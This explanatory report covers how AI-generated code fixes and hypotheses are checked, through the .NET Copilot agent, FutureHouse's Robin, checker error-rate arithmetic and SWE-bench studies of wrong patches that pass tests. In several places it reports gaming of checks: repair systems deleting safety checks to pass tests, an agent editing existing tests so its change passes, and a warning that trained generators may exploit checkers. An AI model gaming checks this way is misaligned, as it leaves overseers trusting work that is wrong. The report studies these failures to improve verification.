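# Verifying AI-generated hypotheses and code fixes before acceptance

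## What has to be checked before an AI-generated hypothesis or code fix is accepted?

Verifying an AI-generated proposal means finding out whether it is right before people rely on it. The proposals covered here are code fixes, which are changes meant to remove a fault in a program, and scientific hypotheses. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright, who works on optimisation and machine learning at Imperial College London, defines a hypothesis as a claim "precise enough to be tested, challenged and potentially proven wrong". Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce both fixes and hypotheses faster than people can check them. Cory-Wright argues that checking has become the bottleneck in science.

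A *candidate* is a proposal that nobody has accepted yet. The *generator* is the system that produced it, and the *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects it. A checker can be a set of automatic tests, another AI model, a proof tool, a laboratory experiment or a person, and most candidates go through several.

### A code fix, from bug report to release

Base64 represents arbitrary data as ordinary text characters, and a program that decodes it has to set aside a block of memory for the result. In January 2026 a developer on the team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, found that the .NET decoder sometimes rejected a block that was big enough. For example, "zA==" decodes to one byte, but when the text had spaces around it, the decoder rejected a one-byte block as too short because it estimated the memory needed from the length of the whole text, including the spaces. The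 developer filed a bug report with a few lines of code that reproduced the fault.

Minutes later a colleague, Stephen Toub, gave the report to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, as he recounted in a Microsoft blog post that March. The agent is an AI system that reads a report, edits the code and submits the result. Its edits made up a *patch*, which it submitted as a *pull request*, meaning a patch plus a request to merge it into the project. The change was tiny. GitHub's *Fix Base64{Url} incorrectly handling small destinations when inputs contain whitespace* (2026), the public page for the pull request, shows that the old code stopped as soon as its estimate was too large, whereas the new code strips the spaces and measures again.

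The agent also wrote tests, which are short programs that run the code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. One checks that the decoder still reports an error when a block really is too small. The project's *maintainers*, who can accept changes, asked for more tests, and the agent added cases for text with spaces in the middle and text containing only spaces. A maintainer merged the patch on 16 January, a day after the agent opened the pull request.

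The agent's lines were correct and stayed unchanged, but they handled only the case in the report. The developer who had reported the fault later thought of other variants, reopened the report and submitted another pull request. Most users get merged code even later, because .NET has one main release a year and monthly servicing updates.

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the agent opened 878 pull requests in the core .NET repository. Maintainers had merged 535 and closed 253 when Toub counted, with 90 still open. They later reverted 3 of the merged ones, a rate of 0.6%, compared with 0.8% for everyone else's. This is somewhat reassuring, but reverts are a crude measure of error. For example, the Base64 patch counts as a success because nobody reverted it.

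### What makes a fix correct

A correct fix removes the fault and preserves the intended behaviour. The benchmark described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), in which AI systems repair real bugs from open-source projects, checks both with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. The second group already passes and must still pass after the fix.

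It can be hard to establish what behaviour is intended. Toub once gave the agent a report claiming that .NET's text-matching library accepted certain odd search patterns it should reject. The agent made the requested change neatly, but it also had to edit some existing tests to get them to pass. Reading those edits, Toub realised that the old behaviour was deliberate and the report was wrong, so he closed both the pull request and the report. He also warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that expect the result of an existing bug, so a later, correct fix will fail them.

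Tests can also fail good patches. In one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the test required a warning in the exact words that the human developers had chosen in a discussion the AI system could not see, so hardly any correct fix would have passed. Researchers therefore often also compare a candidate with a *reference patch*, which is a fix that a human wrote or curated. For security flaws, they may also have a *proof-of-concept input*, which triggers the known flaw, but a patch that stops one such input may leave the flaw open to another.

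Program-repair researchers faced these problems before language models arrived. Their systems, of which GenProg was the best known, searched through edits to a faulty program for a version that passed its tests. A patch that passes the available tests is called *plausible*, whether or not it is correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported and found that only 110 were plausible and only 5 were correct.

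Bad test scripts explain most of the implausible patches. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error, not whether its output was correct. For the programming language PHP, the patched version ran its own test script, so a crash could count as a pass.

More worryingly, 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting a piece of the program. If a safety check goes off wrongly in one test and no other test needs it, removing the check is an easy way to pass. Patches of this sort reopened a hole in libtiff that let a remote attacker run code, and left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three faults, compared with two for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with tests that caught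 its wrong patches, it eventually produced no patches at all, so the better tests filtered out bad patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones.

GenProg's results were not unusual for early repair systems. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports that 8 of 42 patches from such systems were undoubtedly correct, though a single analyst judged each one. Better tests do seem to help when the generator can produce good patches. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that, in an experiment on 998 bugs, test suites that exercised more of the program led to better patches.

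### A hypothesis, from question to use

Robin is a system of cooperating AI agents from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. An *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to rate or compare candidates, ranked the mechanisms by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked idea was to help the cells at the back of the retina swallow and clear debris.

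Robin then went through about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which an LLM judge ranked in a tournament. The scientists tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensitive cells, which are close to what these cells clear in the eye. The team instead used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because beads were available. One compound that looked promising, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin proposed an experiment to see which genes the compound turns up or down, and then a second round of drugs. The team tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

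Robin's analysis put the increase in swallowing at 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment put it at 1.75-fold. Both agree that the drug increased swallowing, but a reader who saw only the larger number would get a very different idea of how well it worked.

Either figure is evidence against the *null hypothesis*, the claim that an expected effect or difference is absent, here that ripasudil leaves swallowing unchanged. It does not establish that the drug works as a treatment. The cells spent one hour with the drug before three hours with the beads, whereas patients lose their sight over years. The abstract of the 2025 preprint used the phrase "a novel treatment". The version published in *Nature* a year later, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), has "promising therapeutic candidates". By then the work included a check in cells taken directly from human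 retinas, according to Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*. Replication, in which other laboratories repeat the experiment, is a separate check. Nature Asia reports that the researchers say the treatments need preclinical and clinical testing.

### What makes a hypothesis correct

A useful hypothesis has to be true, new and testable, and a candidate can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, the hypothesis that ripasudil makes cultured cells swallow more beads is testable and probably true, but whether it is new depends on how novelty is defined. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, and Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps retinal cells swallow debris. Ghareeb and colleagues say the new step was to propose such drugs for the dry form because of that effect.

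*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) lists plausibility, novelty, testability and safety as the default criteria for Google's Co-Scientist, another multi-agent system. Researchers asked it how certain mobile pieces of DNA come to exist across many species of bacteria. Their own group had found the answer but not yet published it. Co-Scientist proposed the same answer, that the DNA packages itself in shells that can attach to the tails of different viruses. This is rather good evidence that the system can reason its way to a true answer. The hypothesis had experimental support and was new to the literature, but it added little to what that laboratory already knew.

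Novelty can also conflict with the other criteria. Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* that the usual ways of scoring hypotheses favour small advances and penalise risky ideas that might matter more. A generator can raise its share of true hypotheses by proposing things that are nearly known.

### Finding an idea and accepting it

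Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the way someone arrives at an idea is a reason to accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton thought that following a sound method of discovery also helped to establish the result. Twentieth-century philosophers mostly separated the *context of discovery*, how an idea comes about, from the *context of justification*, the case for believing it. These terms are usually associated with Hans Reichenbach. Karl Popper held that how an idea occurs to someone is irrelevant to its logical analysis. Later critics replied that people can reason well or badly while forming an idea, but they agreed that no method of finding hypotheses guarantees correct ones.

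On this view, Robin's tournament is part of discovery. An argument that persuades an LLM judge does not replace an experiment. But a candidate's origin carries some information, so a laboratory that can test only five drugs should consider how often the generator's earlier proposals worked.

Some philosophers place *pursuit*, the work of developing an idea, between generating and validating it. This fits practice, where acceptance comes in degrees.

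| Degree of acceptance | Code fix | Hypothesis | Cost of a wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth a look | A maintainer reads the patch | A scientist reads the case for it | Reading time |
| Worth an experiment | Machines build the program and run its tests | A laboratory tries it on cells | Computing time, or staff and materials |
| Merged | The patch joins the shared code | The claim joins the literature and others build on it | Rework, or misdirected research |
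| Deployed | Users run the new release | Doctors treat patients on the strength of it | Outages and security holes, or harm to patients |

The *acceptance threshold* is the minimum probability of being correct that a candidate needs to be accepted, and it should increase from the top of the table to the bottom. Researchers at FutureHouse could test the five drugs without believing that each one would probably work. Giving one to patients requires a much higher probability that it works.

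The two columns differ most in the time and resources the early steps require. A full build of the core .NET code takes 20 minutes or more, but machines can then run the tests as often as needed, so code is often tested before anyone reviews it. The main constraint is reviewers' time. Toub estimates that carefully reviewing a complex change takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the load grows with the number of pull requests. Reading a hypothesis takes little effort compared with testing it. A cell test needs staff, materials and days at the bench, and clinical trials take years.

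Neither a code test nor an experiment is final. A test gives a clear result only for the inputs it covers, and an experiment gives a noisy result that can change with the dose, the cells or the analysis. Maintainers can revert a bad patch quickly, though this won't recover data the patch has already destroyed. A false hypothesis can stay in the literature until someone pays to repeat the work.

### How often the checker is wrong

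Suppose a friend picks 100 mushrooms, 60 of them edible, and an aunt who knows mushrooms sorts them. The friend is the generator and the aunt is the checker. The *base rate*, the share of candidates that are correct before any checking, is 60%. The aunt rejects 6 of the 60 edible mushrooms, so her *false rejection rate*, the share of correct candidates that she rejects, is 10%. She keeps 8 of the 40 poisonous ones, so her *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong candidates that she accepts, is 20%. She keeps 62 mushrooms in total, of which 54 are edible, so the *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is 87%.

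Next week a more careless friend brings 100 mushrooms, of which only 10 are edible. The aunt is just as good at telling them apart as before. She keeps 9 of the edible ones and 18 of the 90 poisonous ones, so her precision drops to a third.

In Microsoft's figures, maintainers merged 67.9% of the agent's pull requests that they had decided on. That rate depends on how good the patches were, which tasks people chose to give the agent, and how strict the reviewers were. Some of the closed patches may have been fine, and some of the merged ones may still be wrong.

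## How can generating and checking be measured separately?

When an AI system proposes many candidates and submits one, its score usually reflects the quality of both the generator and the checker, as does the merge rate for Copilot's pull requests. If the submitted answer is wrong, the generator may never have produced a right one, or the checker may have passed it over. The score is the same in both cases, but a better checker could help only in the second.

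For example, Iyengar shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 maths problems when given up to 10,000 attempts at each. A system that submitted the model's most common answer to each problem got only about 43% right. The system's submissions make it look mediocre at maths, but its main weakness was in choosing among the answers the model generated.

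A single score can also hide which part of the generation failed. *VeriContest*, a benchmark by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can write a program, a formal specification of what the program must do, and a proof that a computer can check. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, succeeded at all three on 6.76% of the problems. Tested on one part at a time, it scored 97.51% on programs, 57.16% on specifications and 13.82% on proofs.

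### A frozen pool of candidates

Evaluators can measure checking separately by collecting candidates once, establishing which are correct by a trusted method, and running every checker on the same pool. Any difference in the results then comes from the checkers. Evaluators report each checker's false acceptance rate and its *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct candidates it accepts (one minus the false rejection rate).

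*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a pool to measure how well AI agents write tests. It has 300 programming tasks with ten candidates each: a reference solution, four other valid solutions and five invalid ones. The labels come from existing test suites, which two experts reviewed first. An agent sees the requirement but not the candidates, and writes tests that should accept all five valid solutions and reject all five invalid ones. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, did this on 28% of tasks. It would have scored 60% by the usual standard, which only requires the tests to fail on the original program and pass on one reference solution.

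The rates at which a checker rejects invalid candidates and accepts valid ones mean little separately, since a checker that rejects everything never accepts a bad candidate. Among the best agents from six model families, the one running GLM 5.3 wrote tests that rejected 86% of invalid solutions, the highest share, but also rejected about half of the valid alternatives.

Testing a checker on one generator's answers shows only how it handles that generator's mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the same 15 models as both generators and checkers, and tested every pairing. Each model made 64 attempts at each of about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers then drew eight of each model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. Without this balancing, a strong generator would supply so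 few wrong answers that it would be hard to measure how often checkers accept them.

The same design would work for hypotheses, but labelling each one as right or wrong would take an experiment. Nearly all the measurements below therefore use code, maths and exam questions, for which the answers are already known. It is still unclear how well the results apply to hypotheses.

### From error rates to precision

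The mushroom example follows from a short formula. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are correct and accepted. The denominator is that share plus the share of all candidates that are wrong and accepted.

A checker might accept 95% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all candidates are correct, 47.5% of the pool is correct and accepted, and 10% is wrong but accepted, so the checker's precision is about 83%. If only a tenth are correct, those shares become 9.5% and 18%, and precision falls to about 35%.

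When few candidates are correct, a checker's precision depends mostly on its false acceptance rate. If a tenth of candidates are correct, a checker that accepts every correct candidate and 20% of the incorrect ones has a precision of only 36%. To reach 95% precision, it would have to cut its false acceptance rate to about 0.6%. If half the candidates were correct, a rate of 5% would be enough.

This also means that precision on a frozen pool is an unreliable estimate of precision in practice. Researchers often make half of the pool correct, as Li and colleagues did, while a much smaller share of real candidates may be correct. It is safer to take the two rates from the pool and put one's own base rate into the formula, provided the pool's candidates are similar to one's own.

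### Trying again until something passes

Many systems keep generating until the checker accepts something. On a given task, this raises the chance that the checker accepts an answer but does not change the precision. Iyengar proves this for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Its chance of submitting a correct answer is the precision multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate. The proof assumes that attempts at a task are independent.

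For the checker above, on a task where a tenth of attempts are correct, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Nothing accepted | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 38.1% | 21.4% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 33.2% | 62.8% |

Ten attempts make correct and wrong submissions each more than three times as likely. More attempts can never raise the share of correct submissions above 35%.

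The best-known work on this ceiling is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The researchers had models write solutions to short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, kept the solutions that passed the original tests, and then ran much more thorough tests on them. The solutions from weaker models were wrong more often, and many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers would have missed both results if they had used the original tests to score the solutions as well as to select them.

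Over a set of tasks, precision falls as the number of attempts per task increases. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 90% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. With one attempt each, the checker above accepts an answer on most easy tasks and on only a fifth of the hard ones, and about 80% of the answers it accepts are right. With unlimited attempts, it accepts an answer on every hard task too, nearly always a wrong one, and precision falls to about 51%. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern. When they set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in detail, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

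Their models are old now, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Iyengar turned it into a planning method in which a developer labels a small pilot sample, estimates the rates, and computes how to divide a budget between generating and checking. The resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice on public data, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. When only one attempt was made at each software issue, the best plan was not to check at all. Filtering patches through an LLM judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and there was no second attempt.

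### The generation-verification gap

Researchers use the term *generation-verification gap* for the difference between how well a model generates outputs and how well that model or another checker verifies them. The term has two nearly opposite meanings.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as Pass@K minus the success rate. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K candidates is correct, and the success rate is the share for which the checker picks a correct one. To estimate the gap, researchers sample K candidates per problem, label each as correct or incorrect, and record which one the checker picks. A large gap means that checking is the weak part. In the Llama example, the gap was 55 points.

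*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) instead compares how often a model answers a question correctly with how often it correctly judges a proposed answer, adjusting for lucky guesses. Here a large gap means that the model is better at checking than at generating. For example, it may fail on "What is the capital of France?" but get "Is Paris the capital of France?" right.

On the first definition, combining checkers can close most of the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in four sets of maths and exam questions 100 times. At least one answer was correct for 91.9% of the questions, and the most common answer was correct for 72.2%. Their system, Weaver, combined scores from 33 weaker checkers, a mix of LLM judges and *reward models* (models trained to score answers). It picked a correct answer for 87.7% of the questions, which reduced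 the gap from about 20 percentage points to 4.

Weaver gives more weight to checkers that seem more reliable. The weighting matters because a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than picking the most common answer. Weaver estimates reliability from how often each pair of checkers agrees, which requires almost no labels. The estimate assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently of one another, both on right answers and on wrong ones. In practice, their mistakes are not entirely independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of each extra checker to biases that the checkers share on hard questions.

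Weaver's success may not generalize either. Iyengar used its published scores to pick among answers from a slightly older Llama model. The picks were correct on 86–93% of a set of maths problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is below the 46–49% from asking a single LLM judge once.

Under the second definition, the gap depends on how much a model has read about a fact. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a right answer before they could produce it, and when they forgot, they lost the ability to produce it first. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could do neither when a fact had little coverage, could only recognise the answer when it had more, and could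 do both when it had plenty.

More worryingly, after training on a changed version of the facts, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one when checking. A model that judges hypotheses from what it learned of the literature in training might also accept superseded findings, though nobody tested this.

A third measure, *verifier gain*, is probably the most useful for deciding whether a checker is worth having. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define it in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* as the checker's precision minus the generator's accuracy. The checker in the formula example therefore has a gain of 33 points when half of the candidates are correct. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, gains were larger for maths and logic puzzles than for questions of fact. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact takes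 about the same knowledge as recalling it. Running a code fix against tests is arguably more like checking a Sudoku, and judging a hypothesis before any experiment is more like checking a fact.

### Wrong labels, easy candidates and trained generators

Errors in a frozen pool's labels limit how accurately it can measure a checker. If 2% of the candidates labelled as incorrect are actually correct, a perfect checker will appear to have a false acceptance rate of 2%. That is more than three times the 0.6% needed in the earlier example, so this pool could not show whether a checker was good enough.

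Errors of this kind survive careful review. Xie and colleagues had experts check the specifications in their benchmark, then ran most of them on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that accepted wrong outputs. One of these, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted the positions −9 and −8.

Easy candidates make a checker look better than it is. Davidson and colleagues note that rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read two patches for the same bug and predict whether they would get the same test results. Most randomly chosen pairs would have been easy to tell apart, so they assembled 170 harder ones, including patches that looked alike although only one fixed the bug. With an ordinary prompt, the model was right on 78%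 of these. It reached 87% on randomly sampled patches, but there it compared each patch with a known correct fix, so the difference isn't only due to easier candidates.

A pool can also go out of date. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a generator rewarded during training whenever a checker accepts its output may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. GenProg did something similar without learning when it searched for edits that passed the tests and mostly found deletions. A pool collected before training would contain few candidates that exploit the checker, so the checker's measured false acceptance rate would be too low. The obvious remedy is to draw new candidates from the trained generator and label them with a method not used in its training.

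### When two checkers make the same mistake

Adding a second checker seems an easy way to reduce false acceptances. How much it helps depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes. If their false acceptance rates are *f₁* and *f₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors on wrong candidates, the share of wrong candidates that both accept is

$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

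*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers that accept 10% and 5% of wrong candidates. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of wrong candidates get past both. If the weaker checker also makes every mistake the better one makes, 5% get past both, so the weaker checker catches nothing the better one misses. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, five times the rate for independent errors.

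Language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The problem may therefore grow as models improve. It also doesn't seem limited to language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a different type of judging model made many of the same errors as LLM judges.

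Asking more judges may not help when they share mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen LLM judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On maths problems, the vote raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Precision on the average problem did not improve. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges already give, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

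Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked answers from another model in its family, and most when it checked answers from a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

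Gorbett and colleagues are less optimistic about mixing model families. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that share rose slightly. The first term of the formula explains much of this, because two inaccurate checkers will accept many of the same false claims even if their errors are unrelated.

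The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues studied one model checking another's work, while Gorbett and colleagues studied two models giving opinions on the same claim. Together they suggest that a model should not check its own work, and that a second checker's accuracy matters more than who made it.

Shared errors are hard to notice in use because the checkers agree. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no labels. Each checker is asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, since it misses cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one. A checker that never contradicts itself would pass however often it was wrong.

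### Why a new generator needs a new measurement

The crossed design shows how much a checker's error rate depends on the generator. On Zhou and colleagues' maths problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which is harder for a checker to detect.

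Suppose this checker accepts 95% of correct answers, and the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Checking then raises the weaker generator's accuracy from 50% to 75%, and the stronger one's from 80% to 82%. The stronger generator is still more accurate after checking, but checking barely improves its results.

Fixed tests have the same problem. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because they measured the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong. That share can be lower for a better model, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of its mistakes, because it makes fewer mistakes. For example, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time, GPT-4o were right 90% of the time, and the tests never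 rejected a correct program, then 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

When a larger model's wrong answers pass a checker more often than a smaller model's, developers can correct part of the difference by moving the pass mark, if the checker gives a score. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model under 19 reward models. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, they passed more often under only 9. A test suite has no pass mark to move, so its users have to write more tests or accept that more wrong answers will pass.

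## Does a code fix that passes its tests solve the problem?

Many published figures on how well AI systems repair software come from SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader then runs tests from the developers' pull request, some to check that the patch resolves the issue and others to check that it broke nothing else.

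Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the full benchmark. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped the 68% in which any of them found a serious problem with the issue text or the tests. The developers looked mainly for tests that reject good patches, so the screening did little about tests that accept bad ones.

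Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own fix, and have no reason to anticipate every other fix someone might try. Wang, Pradel and Liu also point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that the grader runs only the test files the developers changed in that pull request. A patch can therefore break something that another test file covers and still count as a success.

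### A wrong patch that passed

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, normally simplifies expressions automatically, but users can switch this off. When they did, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". SymPy was checking whether either coordinate had an imaginary part, and with simplification off, the check treated every number as if it had one.

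The developers changed the check so that it raises an error only when the imaginary part is definitely not zero. CodeStory, an AI coding agent, instead made SymPy skip the check whenever simplification is off. Both patches remove the incorrect error and pass the benchmark's tests. However, CodeStory's patch also lets SymPy accept a point whose first coordinate really is imaginary, a case the benchmark's tests don't cover. The patch is much like the GenProg patches that deleted a safety check, although CodeStory could not see the tests it had to pass.

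### Comparing AI patches with the developers' patches

Wang and colleagues found this example in a study of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. The researchers first ran all the test files in each project, except tests for coding-style problems such as stray spaces at the end of a line. On average, 7.8% of each agent's patches failed a test that the developers' patch passed. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

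They then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for mistakes the developers' tests miss. It gives a language model the AI patch, the reference patch and the code that calls the changed functions, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The tool runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

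A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct. Half of the wrong ones resolved the issue but broke something else, as in the SymPy case, and another six fixed only part of the problem. Eleven of the 22 passed every test the developers wrote. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by just over 6 points.

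The researchers could not classify the other 51 patches because the issue descriptions did not specify which behaviour the developers wanted. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file for later use. One agent's patch removed the figure's link to its drawing window before saving and left it empty after loading, which is common practice. The developers' patch kept the link available after loading. The person who filed the issue had asked only for saving to work, so either patch could be acceptable.

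If all the unclassified patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31% instead of 11%. Better tests would not settle these cases, since somebody first has to decide what the program should do. The 11% may also be too low because PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model would probably find more differences.

### Adding tests to the benchmark

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. The model first located where in the project each new test belonged and then wrote it, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. Whenever the AI patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault.

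In one task from seaborn, another plotting library, a function that fits curves to data had to handle missing values. In the original test, any row with a missing value was missing both *x* and *y*. A patch from an IBM agent removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one that included a row missing only *x*.

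The new tests exposed gaps in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads the test results. For example, when the log entry for a test in the web framework Django ran over two lines, the program mistook the second line for the test's name. Correcting such faults changed the records for 54% of the Verified tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. The effect on scores was small, but 11 of 45 agents changed rank. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up.

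A second project with the same lead author found far more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had GPT-5 write tests for code near each change that the existing tests did not reach. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the result on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents and rejected 19.8% of them. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 1%. These are the scores of the top five agents, in percent:

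| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8 | 77.8 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4 | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 61.8 |

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected their tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required patches to match details of the reference patch. The table shows the scores after they corrected these tests. When they left out the new tests for those 53 tasks instead, the remaining tests rejected 15.2% of the patches.

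Some of the remaining rejections are arguable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a password to text before handing it to another program, which matters only if the password isn't text, such as a plain number. The developers' patch does convert it, but the issue was about a different way of passing the password. Wang and colleagues might have put these patches among those they couldn't classify. The 11% counts only the certain mistakes in a small sample, while the 20% probably includes some patches that a developer would accept. A reasonable estimate for agents from 2024 and 2025 is that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches were wrong.

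Benchmarks with harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Agents scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, than on SWE-bench Verified at the time, yet the SWE-ABS method reduced scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### Is SWE-bench Verified still useful?

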